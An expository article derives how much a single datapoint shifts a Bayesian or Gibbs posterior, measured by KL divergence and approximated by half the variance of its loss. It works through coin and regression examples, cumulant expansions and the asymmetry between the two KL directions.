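# Estimating from loss variance how much one training example shifts a Bayesian posterior

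## Posteriors, losses and what it means for a datapoint to shift a model

In Bayesian statistics, and in parts of machine learning, a model is a probability distribution over parameters instead of one fixed setting of them. The distribution gives more probability to settings that fit the data well. Adding a datapoint changes the distribution, and some datapoints change it much more than others. Measuring this change helps people find mislabelled examples and decide which data to collect. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the datapoint is added. Its leading term is half the variance of the datapoint's loss over parameters drawn from the earlier distribution, so the ratio of two datapoints' loss variances gives a quick comparison of how much each shifts the model.

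### From loss to posterior

Let θ denote the parameters and x a datapoint, which in supervised learning includes both an input and its label. The *loss* ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly θ fits x. Squared error is a common choice for regression. If the model gives each possible observation a probability p(x | θ), the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x | θ), which grows as x becomes less probable under θ.

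Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, and that under both hypotheses one throw in a thousand leaves it standing on its edge. With natural logarithms, the loss on tails is 0.69 if the coin is fair and 1.61 if it is biased.

Bayes' rule starts from a prior π(θ), the distribution before any data, multiplies it by the likelihood of each datapoint, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. A product of likelihoods is the exponential of minus a sum of losses. The *Gibbs posterior*, which many statisticians call generalised Bayes, keeps this form and allows any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood:

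$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{\pi(\theta)}{Z(D)}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{x \in D}\ell(\theta, x)\Big), \qquad Z(D) = \int \pi(\theta)\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{x \in D}\ell(\theta, x)\Big)\,d\theta$$

Here D is the dataset, and the *temperature* γ > 0 sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. A small γ concentrates the probability on the parameters with the lowest total loss, while a large γ leaves the distribution close to π. Statisticians more often write η = 1/γ and call η the learning rate. Z(D) is the *partition function*, a term from statistical physics for the integral that normalizes the distribution. It depends on the data but not on θ.

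With the negative log-likelihood as the loss and γ = 1, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, as *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) spells out. McAlinn and Takanashi's *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) shows that a Gibbs posterior is Bayesian only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood up to a scale factor and a term that depends on the data alone. The temperature can absorb the scale factor. For instance, squared error at temperature γ gives the same posterior as a model with Gaussian noise of variance γ/2. The data-only term contributes the same factor to the numerator and Z(D), so it cancels.

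Omitting a term that depends on θ, however, changes the posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of a Gaussian with unknown standard deviation σ and the loss y²/(2σ²). The true negative log-likelihood also contains log σ. Without that term, the loss always falls as σ grows, so only the prior limits σ.

Outside the Bayesian case, McAlinn and Takanashi treat the distribution as a randomised decision rule rather than a state of belief, and no probability model fixes γ. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) points out that multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged but changes the Gibbs posterior, because the constant alters the balance between data and prior. A datapoint's influence on a Gibbs posterior therefore depends on the temperature set by γ.

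### How far the posterior moves

Let p₀ be the *baseline posterior*, based on the data already in hand, and p₁ the *updated posterior* once x has joined them. Losses add inside the exponential, so

$$p_1(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\,\exp\big(-\ell(\theta, x)/\gamma\big).$$

The baseline posterior acts as the prior for the new datapoint. The expectation of any quantity f(θ) under the baseline, E₀[f] = ∫ f(θ) p₀(θ) dθ, is its average over draws of θ from p₀. The variance, Var₀[f] = E₀[(f − E₀[f])²], measures how much f varies between draws. If the two coin hypotheses start out equally likely, the loss of tails has expectation 1.15 and variance 0.21.

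For two distributions p and q, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

the average, over draws from p, of the log of the ratio between the two densities. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It also does not depend on how one writes down the parameters, an advantage that Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, mention: recording a variance instead of a standard deviation leaves the divergence as it was. The Gibbs posterior has a description in these terms too. Among all distributions q over the parameters, it is the one that minimises the expected total loss plus γ times KL(q ‖ π).

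The *KL-influence* of a datapoint is KL(p₀ ‖ p₁), the divergence from the baseline posterior to the updated one. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues, May 2026) defines influence this way and sets out how to compare two datapoints by a ratio of loss variances. Wearable devices such as hearing aids often lack the bandwidth to send full recordings, so the researchers asked how much less a datapoint shifts the model if only a coarse version of it is available. They omit the prior, which is equivalent to using a flat one, and set γ = 1.

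For the coin, starting from even odds, one more throw has these effects:

| Throw | Loss if fair | Loss if biased | Probability of "fair" afterwards | KL-influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.027 |
| Tails | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Edge | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.50 | 0 |

The KL divergence is not symmetric. For tails, KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is 0.095, while KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is 0.101. The two directions nearly agree when the shift is small but can differ a lot when it is large, so it's worth checking which one a paper uses. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which collects 18 definitions from neuroscience and psychology, calls KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) "Bayesian surprise", but Itti and Baldi use that name for the reverse direction. Two machine-learning papers on how informative training examples are, *Estimating informativeness of samples with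 Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) and *Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), also use the reverse, putting the distribution trained with the example first and the one trained without it second. KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) has the practical advantage that its exact formula needs only draws from the baseline posterior, so one set of draws serves for every candidate datapoint.

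KL-influence depends on both the datapoint and the baseline. If the odds on the coin being fair start at 99 to 1, tails has a KL-influence of about 0.003, about thirty times less than at even odds. More generally, *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) notes that single observations move a posterior less and less as data accumulate, and considers this a defect for anomaly detection. Its example is the discovery of the J particle, a subatomic particle, where standard Bayesian updating on one observation would barely have shifted physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans. But a small value is correct in such a case if the goal is to measure how far the posterior moved.

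### Influence and the size of the loss

A datapoint can have a large loss without shifting the model. The coin on its edge has by far the largest loss in the table but no influence, because both hypotheses make it equally improbable. Itti and Baldi make the same argument about outlier detection in general. An observation that is very unlikely under every available hypothesis is a strong outlier, but it carries almost no information about which hypothesis is better. Their example is a screen of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps exciting every low-level feature detector but soon stops being surprising in their sense.

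The algebra of the Gibbs posterior gives a more general reason. Adding the same constant to a datapoint's loss for every θ changes neither p₁ nor the KL-influence, so the loss can be made arbitrarily large without moving the posterior. The posterior moves when the loss varies across parameter settings that are plausible under the baseline, which is why the approximation contains the variance of the loss rather than its mean.

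Large losses and large influence often go together in practice. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that mislabelled examples, which tend to have high losses, carry more information about the trained network than correctly labelled ones. For linear regression with squared error, Frehr and colleagues derive a closed form in which KL-influence grows with the squared gap between the label and the prediction, but the weight on that gap shrinks to zero as the posterior's uncertainty about the prediction shrinks to zero. A large error therefore has little influence if no plausible parameter setting would have predicted the label better. Kaiser and colleagues similarly distinguish a sample's informativeness from its difficulty (roughly, how likely a network is to learn it), though difficulty can serve as a proxy for informativeness.

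### Influence and the best-fitting parameter

Much of the machine-learning literature on influence considers one trained network, without a distribution over parameters, and estimates how far its weights would move if a training example were absent. The classical tool is the *influence function*, which *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes as an estimate of how sensitive the optimal parameters are to the weight given to one example in the loss. The standard derivation assumes that the total loss has a single minimum and that training finds it.

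A datapoint can change the posterior without changing the best fit. Suppose a linear regression's prediction at some input is uncertain, and a new datapoint there has a label equal to the mean prediction. The gradient of the datapoint's loss at the best fit is zero, so the influence function is zero and the fitted line does not move. But lines that pass well above or below the new point become less probable, so the posterior narrows. The KL-influence given by the formula of Frehr and colleagues is therefore positive, and is about 0.45 nats if the prediction has a variance of 1.

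Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same kind of gap in trained networks. Random initialisation and random batches make every training run a draw from a distribution over weights, so removing an example changes that distribution. In a one-dimensional regression task, they looked for the example whose removal would most change the model's output at a test input. The answer depended on whether they measured the change in the mean output or the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions. The example ranked first by Wasserstein distance was a neighbour of the one ranked first by change in the mean, and removing it shifted the mean only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. They also identified images of handwritten digits whose removal they predicted would change the variance of a measurement a lot and its mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

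For a single trained network the KL divergence is of no direct use, since two different point masses are infinitely far apart by this measure. Harutyunyan and colleagues get around this by adding Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance Σ to the final weights. If w and w′ are the weights from training with and without the example, the divergence becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(w - w'),$$

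which is just a rescaled squared distance between two best fits. So the two notions of influence agree when the spread of the distribution cannot change. Kaiser and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian around each of the two trained networks, with a covariance from the local curvature of the loss (a *Laplace approximation*). The covariance can then differ between the two, and the divergence gains extra terms for that difference. A datapoint that only sharpens the posterior gets credit under this version and none under the fixed-noise version.

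### Influence and predictions

KL-influence also differs from the change in what the model predicts. After one tails, the coin's predicted probability of heads falls from 0.65 to 0.59. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.009 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.101 nats between the posteriors. The divergence between predictions is never larger than the divergence between posteriors when the predictions come from averaging one fixed likelihood over each posterior, because averaging cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Modirshanechi and colleagues list the divergence between predictions separately, as "postdictive surprise".

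In neural networks, there can be a large gap between how much an example shifts the weights and how much it shifts the outputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues defined separate measures for the information an example gives to the weights and the information it gives to the network's outputs on new inputs, and they report that the two behave in qualitatively different ways. Their approximation for the outputs shows why, because it weights movement in each direction of parameter space by how much the outputs depend on it. A large movement along a direction that hardly affects the outputs therefore contributes almost nothing.

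Data chosen for their effect on a model's parameters may do little to improve its predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, studied active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next examples for people to label. The popular BALD score ranks candidates by how much information their labels should give about the parameters. The score does not depend on which inputs the model will later be used on, so it tends to favour data with little relevance to those inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues replaced it with a score for the expected information about predictions, and the resulting models predicted better across a range of datasets and model types.

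## The exact divergence as a ratio of partition functions

KL-influence compares two normalised distributions, each with a partition function that nobody can compute for most models. But to calculate the divergence, we need only the ratio of the partition functions, not their separate values, and that ratio is an average over draws from the baseline posterior. Frehr and colleagues prove this for a Gibbs posterior without a prior. The same proof works with a prior, because the prior cancels.

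### Deriving the formula

Write ℓ for the new datapoint's loss ℓ(θ, x), let L(θ) be the total loss on the data already in hand, and set γ = 1. The two posteriors are

$$p_0(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}}{Z_0}, \qquad p_1(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)-\ell(\theta,x)}}{Z_1}.$$

Dividing one by the other removes both π and L:

$$\frac{p_0(\theta)}{p_1(\theta)} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\,e^{\ell(\theta,x)}.$$

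Rearranged, this says that (Z₁/Z₀) p₁(θ) = p₀(θ) exp(−ℓ). Now integrate both sides over θ. Since p₁ integrates to one, the left side becomes Z₁/Z₀, and so

$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_0} = \int p_0(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,x)}\,d\theta = E_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big].$$

The KL-influence is the baseline average of log(p₀/p₁), which equals log(Z₁/Z₀) + ℓ. The first term does not depend on θ, so averaging affects only the second:

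$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = \log\frac{Z_1}{Z_0} + E_0[\ell] = \log E_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big] + E_0[\ell].$$

The formula is exact whenever the partition functions and the mean loss are finite, even if the posterior is not Gaussian or the shift is large. At other temperatures, ℓ/γ replaces ℓ in both terms. Removing a point already in the data takes the same algebra with the sign of its loss reversed, as in *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) and *Bayesian Tendon Breakage Localization under Model Uncertainty Using Distributed Fiber Optic Sensors* (2026).

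### Comparing two datapoints

For two candidates a and b, each added on its own to the same baseline data, the ratio of KL-influences is

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_a}{\mathrm{KL}_b} = \frac{\log E_0\big[e^{-\ell_a}\big] + E_0[\ell_a]}{\log E_0\big[e^{-\ell_b}\big] + E_0[\ell_b]}.$$

This is Proposition 3 of Frehr and colleagues. They state it for a high-resolution and a low-resolution version of one datapoint, but the proof uses no relation between the two, so a and b can be any datapoints. The ratio is undefined if b has no influence, so they assume that b has some.

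The coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.8, with equal belief in each, shows the formula at work. (The rare landing on edge makes no difference here, since it scales the probability of heads or tails by the same factor under both hypotheses.)

| Quantity | One head | One tail |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁/Z₀ = E₀[exp(−ℓ)] | (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 | (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 |
| log(Z₁/Z₀) | −0.4308 | −1.0498 |
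| E₀[ℓ] | 0.4581 | 1.1513 |
| KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) | 0.0274 | 0.1015 |

A tail therefore shifts the posterior 3.71 times as far as a head. The ratio depends somewhat on the temperature. If γ is 2 and the odds still start out even, the influences fall to 0.0069 for a head and 0.0260 for a tail, and their ratio rises to 3.78.

Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, derived the same formula for ordinary Bayesian updating and called the result "surprise". He also showed that if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, E₀[exp(−ℓ)] is the model's probability for the observation, averaged over its parameters. KL-influence is then the average loss of the individual parameter settings minus the loss of their averaged prediction. For a tail, the two hypotheses have an average loss of 1.1513, while their averaged prediction of 0.35 has a loss of 1.0498. The difference is zero if every hypothesis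 assigns the observation the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart.

Baldi also worked out the case where the coin's heads probability could be anything from 0 to 1. He describes the belief about it with a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b, if they are whole numbers, correspond to a uniform prior followed by a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails. One more head has a KL-influence of

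$$\log\frac{a}{a+b} + \sum_{k=0}^{b-1}\frac{1}{a+k}.$$

This is 0.307 for the first throw, 0.0256 after nine heads and nine tails, and 0.0025 after 99 of each, consistent with Baldi's result that surprise declines as one over the number of observations. The two possible outcomes of a throw can still differ greatly in influence. After one head and 17 tails, another head has an influence of 0.245, about 87 times the 0.0028 of another tail.

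The formula also covers several datapoints added at once, with ℓ as their summed loss, but their joint influence is not the sum of their separate influences. With the two-hypothesis coin, a head and a tail together have an influence of 0.025, less than either alone, because they favour opposite hypotheses. Two tails have an influence of 0.372, more than three times that of one tail.

### Only the distribution of the loss matters

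Adding a constant c to the loss at every θ lowers log E₀[exp(−ℓ)] by c and raises E₀[ℓ] by c, so the changes cancel in the divergence. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds exp(−ℓ) to zero once ℓ passes about 745, and a language model's total loss on a single document can exceed that. Subtracting the smallest loss among the draws from each loss before taking exponentials avoids the problem without changing the divergence.

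A second property follows from the ratio of the two densities,

$$\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,x)}}{E_0[e^{-\ell}]},$$

which depends on θ only through ℓ. Two parameter settings with the same loss on x keep their relative probabilities, however different they are otherwise. If f₀(u) is the density of the loss at the value u under the baseline, its density under the updated posterior is proportional to f₀(u) exp(−u). The KL divergence between these two one-dimensional distributions is exactly the KL divergence between the full posteriors. So even for a model with a billion parameters, a histogram of one number over baseline draws contains everything that determines the KL-influence.

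However, the histogram does not show the direction of the shift. Suppose a coin's heads probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal belief in each. A head and a tail then have the same distribution of losses and the same KL-influence, 0.223, but they move belief towards opposite hypotheses. A model may likewise learn entirely different things from two datapoints with equal influence.

In practice people estimate the formula by averaging ℓ and exp(−ℓ) over a finite number of draws. The estimate can never be negative, but it is too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample mean tends to fall below the logarithm of the true mean. It is least reliable when rare parameter settings have unusual losses. If 1% of the baseline posterior has a very different loss from the rest, 100 independent draws miss that 1% about 37% of the time. When they do, and the other 99% all have the same loss,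 the estimated influence is zero, whatever its true value.

### Adding the datapoint gradually

Giving x a case weight t between 0 and 1 connects the exact formula to a variance. Let p_t be the posterior at that weight, proportional to p₀ exp(−tℓ), and let E_t and Var_t be the mean and variance under it. Define

$$K(t) = \log E_0\big[e^{-t\ell}\big],$$

so that K(0) = 0 and K(1) = log(Z₁/Z₀). Differentiating once and then again gives

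$$K'(t) = -\frac{E_0[\ell\,e^{-t\ell}]}{E_0[e^{-t\ell}]} = -E_t[\ell], \qquad K''(t) = E_t[\ell^2] - E_t[\ell]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_t[\ell].$$

The mean loss on x therefore falls as x gets more weight, and the variance is the rate at which it falls. Taylor's theorem, with the remainder written as an integral, expands K(1) around t = 0:

$$K(1) = K(0) + K'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,K''(t)\,dt = -E_0[\ell] + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell]\,dt.$$

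Since the KL-influence is K(1) + E₀[ℓ], this leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell]\,dt.$$

For the opposite direction, averaging log(p₁/p₀) = −ℓ − K(1) over the updated posterior gives KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = −K(1) − E₁[ℓ]. Expanding K(0) around t = 1 then yields

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0) = \int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell]\,dt.$$

The weights 1 − t and t sum to one, so adding the two divergences leaves the plain integral of the variance, which is the total fall in the mean loss:

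$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}_t[\ell]\,dt = E_0[\ell] - E_1[\ell].$$

For one tail, the mean loss falls from 1.151 to 0.955. The difference of 0.196 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.101 and 0.095.

Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) derive the same identities in *All in the Exponential Family*, while studying variational autoencoders, generative models that learn an approximate posterior over hidden variables. Their path runs from the approximate posterior to the exact one, and the log of a probability ratio replaces −ℓ. They stress that the two ends of the path can be arbitrary distributions. However complicated p₀ is, the family p_t has the simple form that makes the derivatives of K a mean and a variance.

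A graph of E_t[ℓ] against t shows both divergences as areas. The curve falls from E₀[ℓ] at t = 0 to E₁[ℓ] at t = 1. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at its starting height is KL(p₀ ‖ p₁), and the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height is KL(p₁ ‖ p₀). Together the two areas fill a rectangle of width one and height E₀[ℓ] − E₁[ℓ].

The area under the curve is −log(Z₁/Z₀). *Thermodynamic integration*, a method from statistical physics, estimates such a ratio of partition functions from mean losses at a series of intermediate weights. It can help when baseline draws rarely reach the parameters that dominate E₀[exp(−ℓ)], but only with samples drawn from the intermediate posteriors. Brekelmans and colleagues instead reweight a single set of draws, which takes less computation, but they say this reweighting may be a key limitation of their method.

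If the loss variance changes continuously with the case weight t, the KL-influence equals half the loss variance at some t between 0 and 1, because 1 − t is never negative on that interval and integrates to one half. For one tail, that weight is about 0.40. Using weight zero instead gives half the baseline loss variance, which is also the leading term of the cumulant expansion.

### When the direction matters

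Baldi remarked that the asymmetry of the KL divergence does not matter in most cases. That holds for the coin, but with a strongly skewed loss the direction can matter a great deal:

| Loss under the baseline | KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) | KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) | Var_t[ℓ] at t = 0 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.0274 | 0.0269 | 0.055 and 0.052 |
| One tail | 0.1015 | 0.0949 | 0.210 and 0.171 |
| 20 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 3.96 and almost 0 |
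| 0 with probability 0.01, otherwise 5 | 0.856 | 2.093 | 0.25 and 6.00 |

If the loss is 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, its mean is 0.2 and log E₀[exp(−ℓ)] is log 0.99, or −0.01005, so KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is 0.190. The updated posterior puts practically no probability on the parameters with the high loss, so its mean loss is almost zero and KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is only 0.010. The two differ because the integral for KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) weights the variance by 1 − t and the integral for KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) weights it by t, and nearly all of the variance falls where t is small. It drops from 3.96 at t = 0 to 0.55 at t = 0.1.

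Raising the high loss from 20 to 200 increases KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) to 1.99 but leaves KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) at 0.010. In the extreme case, a coin that is either fair or two-headed lands tails. The two-headed hypothesis then has infinite loss, so KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is infinite if that hypothesis had any probability before the toss. KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is the negative logarithm of the fair coin's earlier probability, or 0.693 at even odds. A datapoint that rules out a small part of the baseline posterior can therefore make KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) very large, even if almost all of the probability stays where it was.

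The last row of the table has the opposite pattern. Parameters that fit the datapoint well hold only 1% of the baseline posterior but 60% of the updated one. The variance rises along the path as belief splits between the two groups of parameters, so weighting it by t gives a larger total than weighting it by 1 − t. In general, KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is larger if the variance falls steadily with t, and KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is larger if it rises steadily. Brekelmans and colleagues observed the first pattern in their experiments, where the larger divergence was the one that averages over the approximate posterior at the start of the path.

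The direction of the KL divergence can change which of two datapoints counts as more influential. Suppose that under one baseline posterior, datapoint a has a loss of 20 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and datapoint b has the same loss distribution as the coin's tail. Then a has almost twice the influence of b when measured by KL(p₀ ‖ p₁), but b has more than nine times the influence of a when measured by KL(p₁ ‖ p₀). So the two directions may rank training examples differently, at least when some examples have losses this skewed.

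KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is useful in some applications. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses it to split the loss of the averaged prediction into the divergence from the old beliefs to the new and the average loss that remains under the new beliefs. For a tail, the loss of 1.050 splits into a divergence of 0.095 and a remaining loss of 0.955. Averaged over the observations the model predicts, KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) equals the mutual information between observation and parameters, which the BALD score in active learning is based on. For the coin, this average is 0.0507. The corresponding average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is 0.0533. Baldi points out that this second average is the mutual information with the two arguments of its KL divergence swapped.

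## The cumulant expansion and the ratio of loss variances

The exact formula for KL-influence contains log E₀[exp(−ℓ)], which depends on the whole distribution of the loss under the baseline. Expanding this term as a power series separates the effects of the distribution's average, width and shape. The average cancels, and the first remaining term is half the variance.

### What cumulants measure

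The *cumulant generating function* of a random quantity Y is the logarithm of the average of exp(bY), as a function of b. The *cumulants* κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the coefficients of its power series:

$$K_Y(b) = \log E\big[e^{bY}\big] = \kappa_1 b + \frac{\kappa_2}{2}b^2 + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}b^3 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}b^4 + \dots$$

If μ is the mean of Y, the first four are

$$\kappa_1 = \mu, \quad \kappa_2 = E[(Y-\mu)^2], \quad \kappa_3 = E[(Y-\mu)^3], \quad \kappa_4 = E[(Y-\mu)^4] - 3\kappa_2^2.$$

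Grant Bunker, in *Cumulants and Moments*, describes the first two cumulants as the position and squared width of the distribution, and the higher ones as deviations of its shape from a Gaussian. The third relates to skewness and is positive if the distribution has a long tail towards high values. The fourth measures how heavy the tails are relative to those of a Gaussian.

Adding a constant to Y changes only κ₁. Multiplying Y by a constant c multiplies κₙ by cⁿ.

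### The series for KL-influence

Now let Y be the new datapoint's loss ℓ, with θ drawn from the baseline posterior, and keep γ = 1 for the moment. Setting b = −1 gives

$$\log E_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big] = -\kappa_1 + \frac{\kappa_2}{2} - \frac{\kappa_3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24} - \dots$$

The KL-influence is this quantity plus E₀[ℓ]. Since E₀[ℓ] is κ₁, the mean cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = \frac{\kappa_2}{2} - \frac{\kappa_3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24} - \dots$$

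The opposite direction follows from the integral of t Var_t[ℓ] over the case weight t. Differentiating the series for K(t) twice gives the variance at each weight,

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell] = \kappa_2 - \kappa_3 t + \frac{\kappa_4}{2}t^2 - \dots,$$

and integrating this against t gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0) = \frac{\kappa_2}{2} - \frac{\kappa_3}{3} + \frac{\kappa_4}{8} - \dots$$

The two directions of the KL divergence agree at second order but differ at third, because Var_t[ℓ] changes as the datapoint gains weight. Its expression shows that it initially falls at rate κ₃. A long tail of high losses tends to make κ₃ positive, and so to make KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) larger than KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

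For the coin at even odds, κ₃ is zero because the two possible losses lie symmetrically around their mean. If the odds are instead 9 to 1 that the coin is fair, a tail has a loss of 0.693 with probability 0.9 and 1.609 with probability 0.1. The cumulants of the loss are then κ₂ = 0.0756, κ₃ = 0.0554 and κ₄ = 0.0292. The first three terms of each series give 0.0298 for KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) and 0.0230 for KL(p₁ ‖ p₀), while the exact values are 0.0298 and 0.0229.

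The agreement at second order extends beyond the KL divergence. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, considers the phi-divergences, a broad family of measures of distance between distributions. For small changes in a datapoint's weight, every sufficiently smooth phi-divergence is approximately proportional to the variance of the log-likelihood. The coefficient on the variance in the leading term is one eighth for the squared Hellinger distance and one half for the KL divergence. These constants cancel in the ratio of two datapoints' divergences, so to leading order the ratio is the same for all of these divergences.

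### The ratio of two variances

Keeping only the second-order term gives KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) ≈ ½ Var₀[ℓ]. For two candidate datapoints a and b, the halves cancel:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_a}{\mathrm{KL}_b} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell_a]}{\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell_b]}.$$

Frehr and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 4, using the same truncation. They assume that |ℓ|, ℓ² and exp(ℓ) have finite averages. These conditions keep the variances finite, but they do not make the discarded terms small.

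For the coin at even odds, the approximation works well:

| Quantity | One head | One tail | Tail divided by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the loss variance, κ₂/2 | 0.0276 | 0.1049 | 3.80 |
| κ₂/2 + κ₄/24 | 0.0274 | 0.1013 | 3.70 |
| Exact KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) | 0.0274 | 0.1015 | 3.71 |
| Exact KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) | 0.0269 | 0.0949 | 3.53 |

Half the variance is about 3% too high for the tail and 1% too high for the head. Because both errors have the same sign, they partly cancel in the ratio, which is 2.5% too high. Including the fourth cumulant removes most of the remaining error.

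The variance also helps with datapoints added together, since the variance of a sum includes a covariance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell_a + \ell_b] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell_a] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell_b] + \mathrm{Cov}_0[\ell_a, \ell_b].$$

For a head and a tail, the covariance of the losses is −0.108, and the approximate joint influence is 0.0249, compared with an exact value of 0.0247. Two tails have perfectly correlated losses, so the approximation gives them four times the influence of one tail, whereas the exact factor is about 3.7.

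### Why the variance is the right quantity

Frehr and colleagues explain the result by saying that a datapoint has more influence if its loss changes greatly across different realisations of the parameters. One can make this more precise by looking at pairs of parameter settings. Adding the datapoint changes the log-odds of θ against another setting θ′ by ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ). If θ and θ′ are independent draws from the baseline posterior, then

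$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell] = \tfrac{1}{4}E_0\big[(\ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta'))^2\big].$$

Half the loss variance is a quarter of the average squared change that the example makes to the log-odds between two plausible parameter settings. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads with probability 0.8. A tail multiplies the odds of "fair" against "biased" by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a head multiplies the odds of "biased" against "fair" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The loss variance for a tail is therefore (log 2.5 / log 1.6)², or 3.80, times the loss variance for a head.

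If all plausible parameters give the same loss on the datapoint, every such change is zero. The datapoint is then no evidence for any of them over the others, as with the coin that lands on its edge.

A high average loss alone therefore does not indicate high influence. Suppose datapoint a has a loss of 9.9 or 10.1, and datapoint b has a loss of 0.5 or 1.5, with the two values equally likely in each case. The average loss of a is ten times that of b, but the variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so b has about 25 times the influence.

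### When the loss is Gaussian

If the loss ℓ is Gaussian under the baseline, with mean μ and variance σ², every cumulant after the second is zero and the KL-influence is exactly half the variance, however large the variance is. Adding the datapoint multiplies the loss density by exp(−ℓ) and renormalises it, which lowers the mean to μ − σ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/2 in both directions.

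A loss that is linear in the parameters has this property if the posterior is Gaussian. Squared error is never negative, so it cannot have the property exactly. It comes close if the label is far from the prediction relative to the prediction's uncertainty, because squared error is then nearly linear over the range of plausible predictions.

Apart from a constant, the Gaussian is also the only distribution whose cumulant series has finitely many nonzero terms. For any other loss distribution, cutting the series at a higher order still leaves out nonzero terms, and the first omitted terms determine whether the added ones make the estimate more accurate.

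### The role of temperature

At temperature γ, the posterior depends on ℓ/γ, so each cumulant κₙ of the loss comes with a factor 1/γⁿ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = \frac{\kappa_2}{2\gamma^2} - \frac{\kappa_3}{6\gamma^3} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24\gamma^4} - \dots$$

Each datapoint's influence is then about Var₀[ℓ]/(2γ²), and the explicit γ² cancels in the ratio of two influences. If the baseline stays the same, raising the temperature γ also shrinks the higher-order terms faster than the leading one, so the coin's exact ratio of 3.71 at even odds rises towards the variance ratio of 3.80.

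But the baseline usually changes too, because it is also a Gibbs posterior. Frehr and colleagues set γ = 1 "without loss of generality" and show that the variance ratio takes the same form at other temperatures. The algebra is correct, since one can always absorb 1/γ into the loss, but the variances in the ratio still depend on γ through the distribution of θ.

Linear regression shows how much this can matter. With squared error and a flat prior, the best fit does not depend on γ, but the variance of the prediction at any input is proportional to it. Call that variance γv, and let r be the gap between a new label and the mean prediction. The variance of the new point's loss is 4r²γv + 2γ²v², so

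$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) \approx \frac{2r^2 v}{\gamma} + v^2.$$

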